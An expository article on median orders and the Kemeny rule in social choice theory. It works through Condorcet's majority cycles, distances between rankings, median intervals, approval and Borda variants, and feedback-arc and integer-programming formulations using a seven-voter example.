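# Median orders: consensus ranking by minimum total distance

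## Rankings, majority cycles and the idea of a median

A median order is a ranking with the smallest total distance to a given collection of rankings, such as the ballots in an election or several judges' rankings of the same competitors. Finding one requires a measure of the distance between two rankings. For every possible ranking, one adds up its distances to all the rankings in the collection, then keeps the ranking with the smallest sum, or all of them if several tie. Median orders belong to social choice theory, which studies how to combine individual preferences into a collective one, and the subject overlaps heavily with discrete mathematics and data analysis. Most voting theorists call the method the Kemeny rule, after the mathematician John Kemeny, who proposed it in 1959.

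The problem behind median orders goes back to 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, found that if a group votes on candidates two at a time, the majority results can be inconsistent with every possible ranking.

### Ballots and the majority cycle

A *ballot* is one voter's preference among the candidates. The simplest kind is a *ranking*, which orders all the candidates without ties (mathematicians call this a "linear order"). It can be written as a string of letters, so cbad means c first, then b, then a, then d. A *weak order* also orders all the candidates but allows ties. The *profile* is the list of all ballots, repetitions included. The mathematics does not require real voters. Monjardet, Barthélemy and colleagues (2009) point out in *Metric and latticial medians* that the "voters" can be criteria and the "candidates" decisions or objects.

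A profile of seven ballots on four candidates, which Monjardet uses in *“Mathématique Sociale” and Mathematics* (2008), is small enough to check by hand:

- three voters: cbad
- two voters: badc
- two voters: adcb

Each of these rankings contains six judgements about pairs. The ballot cbad, for instance, puts c over b, c over a, c over d, b over a, b over d and a over d. Condorcet's method, which Ramon Llull had already proposed in the thirteenth century, breaks up every ballot in this way and counts the votes for each pair separately. Each row below shows how many voters prefer each member of one pair, with their ballots in brackets.

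| Pair | Prefer the first | Prefer the second |
|---|---|---|
| a or b | 2 (adcb) | 5 (cbad, badc) |
| a or c | 4 (badc, adcb) | 3 (cbad) |
| a or d | 7 (all) | 0 |
| b or c | 2 (badc) | 5 (cbad, adcb) |
| b or d | 5 (cbad, badc) | 2 (adcb) |
| c or d | 3 (cbad) | 4 (badc, adcb) |

With seven voters, four make a majority. So a beats c by 4 to 3 and d by 7 to 0; b beats both a and d by 5 to 2; c beats b by 5 to 2; and d beats c by 4 to 3. The *majority margin* is the difference between the two counts, which is 3 for b over a and 1 for a over c.

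No ranking agrees with all six results, because the majority preferences form a cycle: b beats a, a beats d, d beats c, and c beats b. Every candidate loses to another, so none is a clear winner. All seven voters prefer a to d, but following the majority preferences from d to c to b to a would put d above a.

The majority preferences here form a *tournament*, a choice of one preferred candidate in every pair, possibly with cycles. A ranking is a tournament without cycles. The majority relation can contain a cycle even when every ballot is a ranking. Georges-Théodule Guilbaud, the French mathematician who revived interest in Condorcet's work, named this the *Condorcet effect* in *Theories of the General Interest and the Logical Problem of Aggregation* (1952). English-language authors more often call it the "paradox of voting".

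Majorities can form a cycle even when every voter's preferences are consistent. Guilbaud attributed this to the majorities being made up of different people. In the seven-voter profile, the cbad and badc voters form the majority for b over a, the cbad and adcb voters for c over b, and the badc and adcb voters for d over c. No voter belongs to all three majorities, so their results need not be consistent with one another.

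An example of Condorcet's that Guilbaud reproduces gives a good reason not to abandon pairwise counting for first choices. Of sixty voters, 23 rank the candidates ACB, 19 BCA, 16 CBA and 2 CAB. On first choices A leads with 23, ahead of B with 19 and C with 18. In pairwise votes, C beats B by 41 to 19 and A by 37 to 23, and B beats A by 35 to 25. The majorities form the ranking CBA without any cycle, and the leader on first choices comes last. Pairwise counts contain information that first choices omit, and the problem is how to keep it when the majorities form a cycle. A second sixty-voter profile, with numbers that Guilbaud altered slightly from Condorcet's, has a cycle: B beats C by 42 to 18, C beats A by 35 to 25, and A beats B by 33 to 27.

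With three voters and three candidates, each voter has six possible rankings, so there are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 profiles. A majority cycle occurs only when the three voters hold abc, bca and cab between them, or acb, cba and bac. That gives 12 profiles, or 5.6 per cent. In *Social choice theory and the "Centre de Mathématique Sociale"* (2005), Monjardet collects Guilbaud's figures for larger electorates with three candidates: 7.8 per cent for nine voters, 8.4 per cent for twenty-five, and a limit of 1 − (3/π) arccos(1/√3), or about 8.8 per cent, as the number of voters tends to infinity. Cycles are far more likely with more candidates, and with 25 voters and nine candidates the frequency is about 96 per cent. All these figures are based on the assumption that every ranking is equally likely on every ballot, which is not true of real electorates. Guilbaud presented his figures as a count of possible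 cases and made no claim about how often cycles occur in actual assemblies.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule for combining rankings of three or more candidates can meet four demands at once. In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), such a rule would have to turn every possible profile of weak orders into a collective weak order, respect every unanimous strict preference, settle each pair of candidates by the voters' preferences on that pair alone, and avoid a dictator, meaning one voter whose strict preferences always prevail. A method that returns a ranking for every profile, as the median method does, must therefore give up at least one of the other demands.

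### Distance between rankings

Two rankings disagree on a pair of candidates if one puts x above y and the other puts y above x. Their *disagreement distance* is the number of pairs on which they disagree. Statisticians call it the Kendall tau distance, because Maurice Kendall's correlation coefficient tau is the same count rescaled to run from −1 to +1. The rankings abc and bca disagree on {a, b} and {a, c} but agree on {b, c}, so their distance is 2. In the seven-voter profile, cbad is at distance 3 from badc and 4 from adcb, and badc is at distance 3 from adcb. With four candidates, the largest possible distance is 6, between a ranking and its reverse.

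A set with a distance on it is a *metric space* if the distance behaves as distances on a map do. It is never negative, it is zero only between a point and itself, it is the same in both directions, and a detour through a third point never makes the journey shorter:

d(P, Q) ≤ d(P, R) + d(R, Q).

The disagreement distance satisfies this last condition, the triangle inequality. If P and Q disagree on a pair, R must agree with one and disagree with the other, so every disagreement counted on the left of the formula is also counted once on the right.

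For three candidates, a small diagram can show all the possible rankings. A line joins two rankings that are one step apart, meaning that swapping two neighbouring candidates turns one into the other.

```
          abc
        /     \
     bac       acb
      |         |
     bca       cab
        \     /
          cba
```

Swapping two neighbours changes the order of exactly one pair, so each line has length 1, and the distance between any two rankings is the number of lines on the shortest path between them. Going from abc to bca takes two steps, through bac, and going from abc to its reverse, cba, takes three in either direction. The same construction works for more candidates, but the diagram soon becomes too large for a page, since four candidates have 24 rankings and fifteen have 1,307,674,368,000.

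Guilbaud noticed in a footnote that the six rankings can be arranged around a circle in this way, which helps show how the Condorcet effect arises. Each pairwise vote divides the circle in half. The rankings with a above b are abc, acb and cab, which are next to each other, and those with b above a are the three opposite. A majority cycle of a over b, b over c and c over a requires three different halves to each contain more than half of the voters. The rankings abc, bca and cab each lie in two of those halves, while the other three lie in only one. So the cycle comes from voters concentrated at these three rankings, which are evenly spaced, two steps apart. There can be no cycle if all the voters are in one half of the circle.

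To allow for ties, one can treat each preference as a set of ordered pairs, with (x, y) in the set if x ranks at least as high as y. The *symmetric difference distance* between two preferences is the number of ordered pairs that belong to one but not the other. Between two rankings, it is twice the disagreement distance, because a disagreement on x and y involves both (x, y) and (y, x). A tie between x and y contains both pairs, so it differs from either strict order by one pair, half as much as a reversal.

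### The median, from numbers to general spaces

The median of a list of numbers is the middle value. The median of 1, 2, 3, 10 and 14 is 3, while the mean is 6. Replacing 14 with 1,000 raises the mean to 203.2 but leaves the median at 3, because the median depends only on the order of the numbers, not on the gaps between them.

The median is also the point with the least total distance to the numbers in the list, and this property extends to objects other than numbers. From 3 the distances are 2, 1, 0, 7 and 11, which add up to 21; from the mean they add up to 24. The property holds for any list because a point moving right along the number line moves away from every number on its left and towards every number on its right at the same rate. The total distance falls as long as more numbers lie on the right, and rises once more lie on the left. It is therefore smallest in the middle of the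 list (with an even count, anywhere between the two middle values). Pierre-Simon Laplace proved the equivalence for probability distributions in 1774, and Antoine-Augustin Cournot introduced the word "median" in 1843, as Monjardet notes in *Marc Barbut au pays des médianes* (2013). The mean instead minimizes the sum of *squared* distances.

Points in a plane have no left-to-right order, and so no middle value, but we can still look for the point with the least total distance to them. Pierre de Fermat set this problem for three points in 1629, and Evangelista Torricelli and Bonaventura Cavalieri solved it in the 1640s. If every angle of the triangle is smaller than 120 degrees, the best point is the one from which the three corners appear 120 degrees apart; otherwise it is the corner with the largest angle. This is not the centre of gravity, which is where the triangle's three medians meet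 and which minimises the sum of squared distances. Monjardet recounts that in 1930 the statistician Eells pointed out that the United States Census Bureau had been confusing the two ideas for twenty years in its account of the centre of the American population.

Adolphe Quetelet had proposed to describe a population by its "average man", whose height, weight and other traits are all averages. Critics, including Cournot, objected that such a man might be impossible. Similarly, averaging the sides of the right-angled triangles 3, 4, 5 and 5, 12, 13 gives 4, 8, 9, which are not the sides of a right-angled triangle. The Italian statistician Corrado Gini had this problem in mind, as well as geography, when he suggested in 1914 taking the point of least total distance as the central value of data with several dimensions. Maurice Fréchet, who had introduced metric spaces in his doctoral thesis,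 proposed the same point in 1949 as one of several possible central values for abstract spaces.

In any metric space, a median of the points P₁, …, Pₙ is a point M *of that space* that minimises d(M, P₁) + … + d(M, Pₙ). The requirement that M belong to the space matters for voting because the majority relation can be cyclic. A cyclic majority relation is like the average man, assembled from parts that cannot belong to one individual, and Condorcet called it an "impossible opinion". If the space contains only rankings, every median is a ranking, whatever the ballots. At least one median exists because the number of rankings is finite. There may be several, and together they form the *median set*.

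### From Condorcet's remedy to the median procedure

To resolve a cycle, Condorcet proposed striking out the propositions with the smallest majorities, one after another, and adopting the ranking that the remaining ones give. With three candidates, this is clear enough. In the cyclic sixty-voter profile, one strikes out the 33 to 27 majority for A over B, and the other two results settle the order. With four or more candidates, it is hard to know whether he meant to strike out a narrow majority that belongs to no cycle, or what should happen if a pair ends up undecided.

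For well over a century, hardly anybody paid attention to Condorcet's majority cycles. The mathematician Joseph Bertrand thought Condorcet's book unreadable, and Isaac Todhunter, who worked through it for his history of probability, missed the importance of the cycles. Arrow's book appeared in 1951, and he lectured in Paris in June 1952. A journal printed the lecture in the same issue as Guilbaud's paper. Guilbaud interpreted Condorcet's remedy as choosing a "lesser evil", the ranking whose pairwise judgements have the most votes behind them in total.

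Young (1988), in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting*, arrived at the same ranking from a different part of Condorcet's work. Condorcet supposed that the candidates have a true order, which voters perceive with some error, and Young concluded that the most probable true order is the ranking with the greatest pairwise support. Reaching the same ranking in two such different ways is decent evidence for this reading of Condorcet, and Monjardet adds that Condorcet's less familiar writings on elections tend to support it. It is still an interpretation, however, and Monjardet concedes that for some profiles none of the procedures extracted from Condorcet's own wording leads to a median ranking.

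Guilbaud's paper introduced distance to the subject. Monjardet reads it as already treating majority voting as the search for a median among all binary relations, including cyclic ones. In 1959, Kemeny turned least total distance into a rule for choosing a collective order. Roubens, in *Mediane et methodes multicriteres ordinales*, describes the rule as summarising a family of weak orders by the weak order with the least total symmetric difference distance to them. Brunk and Hays independently reached the same median ranking by different formulations in 1960, but almost nobody noticed. Monjardet attributes the wider recognition of Kemeny's proposal to the success of the textbook in which Kemeny and J. Laurie Snell reprinted it.

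In a 1961 note, Marc Barbut, a colleague of Guilbaud's in Paris, took Laplace's equivalence for numbers between the middle value and the least total distance and extended it to distributive lattices, a wide class of ordered structures. He applied the result to preferences in *Médianes, Condorcet et Kendall*, a note that circulated from 1967 and appeared in a journal in 1980. Barbut showed that Guilbaud's ranking of greatest support and Kemeny's ranking of least distance are the same, because every pairwise vote either agrees or disagrees with a ranking. Monjardet later listed twenty-two equivalent formulations of the rule, which helps explain why people kept rediscovering it.

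By then the same idea had appeared in cluster analysis, the branch of statistics that sorts objects into groups. Suppose several experts each divide the same plants into classes, and we want a single classification to represent them all. In 1965 Régnier proposed defining a distance between classifications and looking for the one with the least total distance to those of the experts, which is Kemeny's method with classes in place of ranks. *The median procedure in cluster analysis and social choice theory* (Barthélemy and Monjardet, 1981) gave the two fields a common framework. Its *median procedure* takes a set of possible outcomes and a distance on it, and assigns to every profile its full set of medians. The outcomes can differ in kind from the ballots. For instance, one may look for the ranking nearest to a collection of tournaments. The survey already had about 200 references, and Monjardet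 and colleagues guessed in 2009 that the literature had at least tripled since then, with cluster analysis as one of the heaviest users of medians.

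## How medians are read off from pairwise counts

To apply the median procedure, one must decide which ballots to accept, which outcomes to allow and how to measure the distance between them. Monjardet and colleagues write D for the set of admissible ballots and M for the set of admissible outcomes. Both sets consist of *relations*, which are sets of ordered pairs of different candidates. The pair (x, y) means that x ranks at least as high as y. Rankings, weak orders and tournaments are all relations, but so are many sets of pairs that would make no sense as a preference.

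The *remoteness* E(R) of an outcome R is the sum of its symmetric difference distances to all the ballots in the profile. The median set contains every R in M with the smallest remoteness.

Monjardet (1979), in *Relations à «éloignement minimum» de relations binaires. Note bibliographique*, lists more than a hundred works on relations of minimum remoteness, and in some of them the outcome is of a different kind from the ballots. In 1964 Zahn, for instance, approximated symmetric relations, which can record which objects resemble one another, by divisions of the objects into classes. Often M contains D and more besides, as when the voters submit rankings and any tournament will do as an outcome. But neither set has to contain the other. Endriss (2018), in *Judgment Aggregation with Rationality and Feasibility Constraints*, gives an example in which five town councillors vote on three projects:

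| Councillor | School repairs | Summer festival | Parking lot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no |
| 2 | no | no | yes |
| 3 | yes | no | yes |
| 4 | yes | yes | no |
| 5 | yes | yes | yes |

Every councillor must vote for at least one project, but the council may fund none. A councillor may vote for all three, but the town cannot afford to fund them all, even though each has a majority. If the distance between two decisions is the number of projects on which they differ, then funding the school and the festival has a remoteness of 6, as does funding the school and the parking lot. Every other affordable decision has a remoteness of at least 7.

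The median set therefore has two members, and the procedure doesn't choose between them. Endriss notes that one might prefer the school and the parking lot because the other decision goes against Councillor 2 on all three projects. That is a reasonable tie-breaker, but it isn't part of the procedure.

### The remoteness formula

Pairwise counts are enough to compute the remoteness of an outcome R. Let N(x, y) be the number of the n ballots that contain the ordered pair (x, y). R differs on this pair from n − N(x, y) ballots if it contains the pair, and from N(x, y) ballots if it doesn't. The remoteness is the sum of these differences over all ordered pairs.

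Now start with an empty outcome, which contains no pairs at all. Its remoteness is the total number of pairs in all the ballots, which we can call C. Putting (x, y) into the outcome replaces a cost of N(x, y) with a cost of n − N(x, y), so the remoteness falls by

w(x, y) = N(x, y) − (n − N(x, y)) = 2N(x, y) − n.

This is the number of voters with the pair minus the number without it. If it is negative, the remoteness rises. Since every pair makes its own separate contribution, the remoteness of any outcome is

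E(R) = C − (the sum of w(x, y) over all pairs (x, y) in R).

C depends only on the ballots, so the medians are the outcomes in M with the largest sum of w. Two electorates with the same table of pairwise counts therefore have the same medians, whatever M is, even if they have no ballots in common.

When the ballots are rankings, every voter without (x, y) has (y, x) instead. In that case w(x, y) is simply the majority margin of x over y, and w(y, x) is the same number with the opposite sign. In the seven-voter profile (three cbad, two badc, two adcb), each ballot contains six pairs, so C = 42. The six pairs with positive w are:

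| Pair | Voters with it | Voters without it | w |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a, d) | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| (b, a) | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| (b, d) | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| (c, b) | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| (a, c) | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| (d, c) | 4 | 3 | 1 |

The ranking cbad contains the first four of these pairs, plus (c, a) and (c, d), which each have w = −1. The sum is 7 + 3 + 3 + 3 − 1 − 1 = 14, so the remoteness of cbad is 42 − 14 = 28. We can check this directly from the ballots. The disagreement distances from cbad to the three kinds of ballot are 0, 3 and 4, and these ballots were cast by three, two and two voters, so the total is 3 × 0 + 2 × 3 + 2 × 4 = 14. The symmetric difference distance is twice the disagreement distance, which again gives 28.

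By the formula, adding a missing pair (x, y) to an outcome lowers the remoteness by w(x, y), and removing a pair (x, y) raises it by w(x, y). The empty outcome has remoteness 42. Adding the pairs in the order of the table lowers this to 35, 32, 29, 26, 25 and finally 24. Any further change raises the remoteness. For example, removing (a, c) gives 25, and so does adding (c, a) while keeping (a, c). Doing both, which reverses the order of a and c, gives 26.

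### The median interval

Suppose first that M contains every relation, so each pair can be included or left out independently of the others. A median must then contain every pair with positive w, because adding a missing one would lower the remoteness, and no pair with negative w, because removing one would also lower it. Including or leaving out a pair with zero w doesn't change the remoteness.

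The *strict majority relation* contains the pairs that appear on more than half the ballots, and the *weak majority relation* contains those that appear on at least half. The medians are therefore exactly the relations R for which

strict majority relation ⊆ R ⊆ weak majority relation.

Monjardet and colleagues call this set of relations the *median interval*. The name comes from lattice theory, which also provides a more general version of the result. All members of the interval have the same remoteness, C minus the sum of the positive values of w. If k ordered pairs each appear in exactly half the ballots, each of those pairs can be included or left out, so there are 2ᵏ medians. With an odd number of voters, k is zero and the median is unique.

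The seven-voter profile has one median relation, made up of the six pairs in the table. It is the cyclic majority relation, and its remoteness is 24.

If one of the two adcb voters does not vote, six ballots remain, and the contests between a and c and between c and d are tied at 3 to 3. The other results are 6 to 0 for a over d, 5 to 1 for b over a and for b over d, and 4 to 2 for c over b. Four ordered pairs, (a, c), (c, a), (c, d) and (d, c), appear on exactly half the ballots, so there are 2⁴ = 16 medians, each with a remoteness of 20. Some medians put a above c, some put c above a, some contain both pairs and so tie a with c, and some contain neither and so leave a and c uncompared.

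Zwicker derives the same interval in *Universal and Symmetric Scoring Rules for Binary Relations*. He acknowledges that this result may make the procedure look trivial, since with no restriction on outcomes it is just majority voting on each pair. But he replies that restricting the ballots and the outcomes produces a surprising range of familiar voting rules.

The interval stays the same even if some pairs matter more than others. Bhattacharya and Gravel (2021), in *Is the preference of the majority representative?*, consider distances that give each ordered pair its own positive weight and add up the weights of the pairs on which two relations differ. Such a distance multiplies each w(x, y) by a positive number, which can change the size of the gain or loss from including a pair but not its sign, so the medians do not change.

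They also prove a converse. A relation lies *between* two others if it contains every pair they share and no pair that both lack. If a majority relation, meaning any member of the median interval, minimises the summed distance for every profile, then the distance between two relations must equal the sum of their distances to any relation between them. They prove that the distances with this property are exactly the weighted ones.

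Their example of a distance without this property is Spearman's, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between each candidate's positions in two rankings. The ranking bac lies between abc and cba, but the distance from abc to cba is 2√2, or about 2.8, while the distances from abc to bac and from bac to cba add up to √2 + √6, or about 3.9.

Bhattacharya and Gravel conclude that the majority relation is the most representative of all relations. This is true in this sense, but the majority relation can be cyclic, so the theorem is little help to anyone who needs a ranking. When M is smaller, including one pair can force out another, so the weights start to matter.

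### Tournaments and rankings as outcomes

For a smaller M, Monjardet and colleagues note that if any members of M lie in the median interval, those members are the only medians in M. This is because the relations in the interval have the lowest remoteness of all relations, and any relation outside it has a higher remoteness.

This determines the medians when the outcomes are tournaments and the ballots are rankings or tournaments. Each voter has exactly one of the opposite pairs (x, y) and (y, x), so the two cannot both appear on more than half the ballots, and at least one must appear on at least half. Adding either order for each tied pair of candidates to the strict majority relation therefore gives a tournament inside the interval. The median tournaments are the majority tournament with its ties broken in any way, so t tied pairs give 2ᵗ medians.

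With seven voters, the only median tournament is the cyclic majority relation. With six voters, two contests are tied, so four of the sixteen median relations are tournaments.

A relation can be extended to a ranking only if it has no cycle, so the interval contains a ranking only when the strict majority relation has no cycle. In that case, the median rankings are all the rankings that agree with every strict majority. The strict majority relation of the six-voter profile has no cycle. It puts c over b, b over a, and a over d, so cbad is the unique median ranking. The other three median tournaments all contain cycles.

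When the seventh voter returns, both ties become 4-to-3 majorities, for a over c and for d over c. The interval then contains only the cyclic tournament and no ranking, so finding the nearest ranking becomes a separate problem.

### Approval ballots with ranking outcomes

In approval voting, each voter approves any number of candidates, and the candidate with the most approvals wins. An approval ballot is a weak order in which the approved candidates tie at the top and the others tie at the bottom. Barthélemy and Monjardet did not discuss such ballots in 1981, and according to Zwicker they concentrated on cases where the ballots and outcomes are of the same type. Zwicker proves that with approval ballots in D and rankings in M, the median procedure orders the candidates by their number of approvals.

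The remoteness formula gives a short proof. A ranking has to contain either (x, y) or (y, x). Choosing (x, y) makes the remoteness lower by

w(x, y) − w(y, x) = 2(N(x, y) − N(y, x))

than choosing (y, x). Voters who approve both candidates, or neither, have both pairs on their ballots and cancel out. What remains is the number of voters who approve x but not y, minus the number who approve y but not x. This is the same as the difference between the two candidates' total approvals, since anyone who approves both adds one to each total. So for every pair of candidates, the lower remoteness comes from putting the one with more approvals on top. Ordering the candidates by approvals does this for all pairs at once, and no cycle can arise, because the totals are just numbers. Candidates with equal totals can go in either order, and each order gives a median.

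These rankings need not lie in the median interval. *Cycles and Intractability in a Large Class of Aggregation Rules* (Zwicker, 2018) gives an example in which 99 of 100 voters are indifferent between a and b, and one prefers a. All 100 ballots contain (a, b) and 99 contain (b, a), so the median among all relations is a tie. If the outcome must be a ranking without ties, the single voter's preference puts a first.

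For the seven-voter profile, the result depends on how many candidates the voters approve. The totals below assume that each voter approves the same number from the top of their ranking.

| Approvals per voter | a | b | c | d | Median rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 | cabd, cbad |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 2 | bacd |
| 3 | 7 | 5 | 5 | 4 | abcd, acbd |

The voters' underlying preferences are the same in every row, but the leader changes from c to b to a because the procedure uses only the pairwise counts, which change with the ballots. When each voter approves only one option, the procedure is ordinary plurality voting.

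### Ranking ballots with a single winner

The other variation keeps complete rankings as ballots but restricts M to outcomes of the form "x wins, and all the others tie". The median procedure then elects the winner under Jean-Charles de Borda's rule, which gives a candidate one point on each ballot for every candidate ranked lower. Candidate x's total is therefore the sum of the pairwise counts N(x, y) over all other candidates y. In the seven-voter profile, a scores 2 + 4 + 7 = 13, b scores 5 + 2 + 5 = 12, c scores 3 + 5 + 3 = 11, and d scores 0 + 2 + 4 = 6.

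The outcome "x wins" contains (x, y) for every other candidate y. It also contains both (y, z) and (z, y) for every two losers y and z, because they tie. With rankings as ballots, w(y, z) and w(z, y) add up to zero, so the losers' pairs have no effect on the remoteness. If there are m candidates, this leaves

E = C − (sum of w(x, y) over all y) = C + n(m − 1) − 2 × (Borda score of x).

The higher the Borda score, the lower the remoteness. For the seven voters the formula becomes 63 − 2 × (Borda score), which gives 37 for a, 39 for b, 41 for c and 51 for d. So a wins, even though b beats a by 5 to 2 in a direct vote. Declaring b the winner would also put b above c, against another majority of 5 to 2, whereas a's loss to b is offset by its unanimous victory over d. The median ranking for the same ballots, cbad, has c at the top, so the median winner depends on what kind of outcome is wanted.

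The same cancellation works if several candidates may share the upper level. The pairs within each level cancel, so an upper-level candidate with Borda score s contributes 2s − n(m − 1) to the sum of w. This is positive exactly when s is above the average Borda score. The median outcome therefore puts every candidate with an above-average score in the upper level and every candidate with a below-average score in the lower. The average in the seven-voter profile is 10.5, so a, b and c go into the upper level and d into the lower, with a remoteness of 33. This is the *Borda mean rule*, and Nanson's voting method, which eliminates candidates in rounds, uses it as one step. Zwicker points out that it is approval voting with the roles of D and M exchanged, because the distance between a ranking and a two-level order is the same whichever of them is the ballot.

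With approval ballots and a single winner, the median can differ from the approval winner because of the ties on the ballots. Zwicker first listed the two as the same but later corrected this. The outcome "x wins" contains every ordered pair except those that put another candidate level with x or above it, so the median picks the x with the fewest such pairs on the ballots. A voter who disapproves of x has one for each of the other m − 1 candidates, while a voter who approves x has one only for each of the other approved candidates. Approving x therefore removes as many of these pairs as there are candidates the voter disapproves of, so an approval carries more weight on a ballot with few approvals.

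Three voters are enough to show the difference. Two approve a, b and c, and the third approves only d, so a, b and c have two approvals each and d has one. But each of the first two ballots gives its approved candidates a weight of 1, while the third gives d a weight of 3. The remoteness is 12 if d wins and 14 if any other candidate wins, so d wins under the median procedure even though two of the three voters do not approve d. The outcome "d wins" also keeps a, b and c tied, as all three ballots do.

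Zwicker's alternative ignores this agreement about ties. It scores only the pairs that the outcome puts in strict order, each by the number of voters who strictly prefer the higher-placed candidate minus the number who strictly prefer the other. In the three-voter example, a, b and c then tie for first place, as they do in approval voting. The alternative and the median procedure always agree when either the ballots or the outcomes are rankings, but can differ when both allow ties. Zwicker has in mind cases such as a hiring subcommittee whose members each sort the applicants into strong, possible and unsuitable, and want a collective list with the same three groups.

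## Median rankings when majorities form a cycle

For the seven voters (three cbad, two badc, two adcb), the median interval contains only the majority tournament, which has a cycle and a remoteness of 24. Any ranking must go against at least one majority in that cycle, so its remoteness is greater than 24. The median rankings are those with the smallest increase.

### Overruling the smallest margins

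A ranking *overrules* a majority if it puts x above y although most voters prefer y to x. When a ranking follows the majority on a pair, only the minority disagrees with it, so the number of disagreements is the smaller of the two pairwise counts. When it overrules the majority, the number of disagreements is larger by exactly the margin. Adding up all the pairs gives an identity that Peters (2026), in *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters*, takes as his starting point:

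total disagreements = sum of the smaller counts + sum of the overruled margins.

A ranking's total number of disagreements is the sum of its disagreement distances to the ballots, which is half its remoteness. The smaller counts depend only on the ballots, so a median ranking minimizes the total margin of the majorities it overrules.

In the seven-voter profile, the smaller counts for the six pairs are 2, 3, 0, 2, 2 and 3, which sum to 12. The ranking cbad overrules two majorities, a over c and d over c, each with a margin of 1, so its total distance is 12 + 2 = 14. The ranking badc overrules only one, c over b, but with a margin of 3, so its total distance is 12 + 3 = 15. Overruling the two narrow majorities therefore adds less distance than overruling the one large majority.

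The *support* of a ranking is the number of pairwise judgements on the ballots that agree with it. Guilbaud took Condorcet to be maximising this number. The seven ballots contain 42 judgements, so a ranking's support is 42 minus its total distance.

| Ranking | Overruled margins | Total distance | Support | Remoteness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cbad | 1 + 1 = 2 | 14 | 28 | 28 |
| badc | 3 | 15 | 27 | 30 |
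| adcb | 3 + 3 = 6 | 18 | 24 | 36 |
| abcd | 3 + 3 + 1 = 7 | 19 | 23 | 38 |

(The support and the remoteness of cbad are both 28 by coincidence.)

Monjardet notes that one can confirm that cbad has the greatest support by checking all 24 rankings. The cycles give a shorter argument. One cycle is b over a, a over c and c over b, and another is b over d, d over c and c over b. Each has margins of 3, 1 and 3, in that order. Every ranking must overrule at least one majority in each cycle. Overruling c over b breaks both cycles, but its margin is 3. A ranking that keeps c over b must overrule another majority in each cycle, and the ones with the smallest margins are a over c and d over c, with margins of 1 each. The overruled margins therefore total at least 2 in any ranking, and only cbad overrules exactly these two majorities, so it is the unique median ranking.

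Condorcet's own instructions also happen to give cbad here, because striking out the two smallest majorities leaves c over b, b over a, b over d and a over d.

When the majorities among three candidates form a cycle, a ranking must overrule at least one of them and need not overrule more. The median ranking therefore overrules the majority with the smallest margin. In Condorcet's cyclic profile of sixty voters, the smallest margin is A's majority of 6 over B, so the median ranking is BCA. Its total distance is the sum of the three minorities plus the overruled margin, or 18 + 25 + 27 + 6 = 76.

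If the majorities in a cycle have equal margins, overruling any one of them adds the same amount to the total distance. Suppose three voters submit xyz, yzx and zxy. Then x beats y, y beats z and z beats x, each by 2 to 1. The smaller counts add up to 3, and every ranking must overrule at least one majority, which adds its margin of 1, so the total distance is at least 4. Each of the three ballots achieves this, since it is at distance 0 from itself and 2 from each of the others. The other three rankings, zyx, xzy and yxz, each overrule two majorities and have a total distance of 5. The median set therefore consists of the three ballots. No method that treats the candidates alike could pick just one of them, because renaming x as y, y as z and z as x gives the same three ballots.

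The same happens with longer cycles. Desharnais and Hamel, in *Automedians sets of permutation*, state that if the m ballots are a ranking of m candidates and its other rotations, the median set is exactly the set of ballots. Moving the top i candidates to the bottom of a ranking reverses their order relative to the other m − i candidates, which creates i(m − i) disagreements. Summing over i from 1 to m − 1 gives the total distance of each median, (m + 1)m(m − 1)/6, which is 4 for three candidates and 10 for four.

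### Arcs, matrices and 0-1 variables

The margins form a graph with a point for each candidate and an arrow, or *arc*, from the winner to the loser of each pairwise vote. Each arc's weight is the margin of that vote. Finding a median ranking means finding the set of arcs with the least total weight whose reversal leaves no cycles. In the seven-voter graph, these are the arcs from a to c and from d to c.

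The least total weight is the same whether one deletes arcs or reverses them. Once the deletions have broken every cycle, some ranking agrees with all the remaining arcs, and the only majorities it can overrule are those of the deleted arcs. Computer scientists call this the *weighted feedback arc set problem*: choose at least one arc from every cycle, with the least total weight. The argument for cbad used this approach.

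The margins can also go into a square table, with the same order of candidates for the rows and the columns. The entry in row x and column y is the margin of x over y if x wins, and zero otherwise. In the order c, b, a, d, the table for the seven voters is

```
      c   b   a   d
c     0   3   0   0
b     0   0   3   3
a     1   0   0   7
d     1   0   0   0
```

An entry below the diagonal is an overruled margin, because it belongs to a candidate who beats someone higher in the order. The entries below the diagonal add up to 2 here, but they would add up to 7 in alphabetical order, as the row for abcd in the earlier table shows. A median ranking is an order that makes this sum as small as possible. Slater used the same kind of table in 1961 for tournaments in which every win counts as 1. In a related problem called *triangulation*, economists reorder a table of exchanges between industries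 to make the sum above the diagonal as large as possible.

Monjardet and colleagues also write the problem as a *0-1 linear programme*, meaning that one maximises a weighted sum of variables that can only be 0 or 1, subject to linear constraints. For every two different candidates x and y, let p(x, y) be 1 if the ranking puts x above y and 0 if it does not. The programme is then to maximise

the sum of w(x, y) p(x, y) over all ordered pairs

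subject to

- p(x, y) + p(y, x) = 1 for every two candidates;
- p(x, y) + p(y, z) − p(x, z) ≤ 1 for every three candidates, in every order;
- p(x, y) = 0 or 1.

The equation makes the outcome a tournament. The inequality is the transitivity constraint. If x is above y and y is above z, its left side is 2 − p(x, z), so p(x, z) must be 1. With four candidates there are 12 variables, 6 equations and 24 transitivity constraints. The majority tournament of the seven voters violates six of these constraints, three for each of its two cycles of three candidates. For example, p(b, a) and p(a, c) are both 1, but p(b, c) is 0.

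These constraints cover only three candidates at a time, but they exclude longer cycles as well. Suppose that x beats y and y beats z in a longer cycle. If z beats x, these three form a cycle. If x beats z, skipping y leaves a cycle with one candidate fewer. Repeating this step eventually produces a cycle of three, which the constraints rule out. This form is useful because general optimisation software can work on it without any methods specific to voting.

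### Which margins a profile can produce

Each of these forms uses no information about the voters except the margins. How complicated the cycles can be therefore depends on which margins rankings can produce. Rankings restrict the margins in one way. When n voters submit rankings, w(x, y) = 2N(x, y) − n, so all the margins are even if n is even and odd if n is odd.

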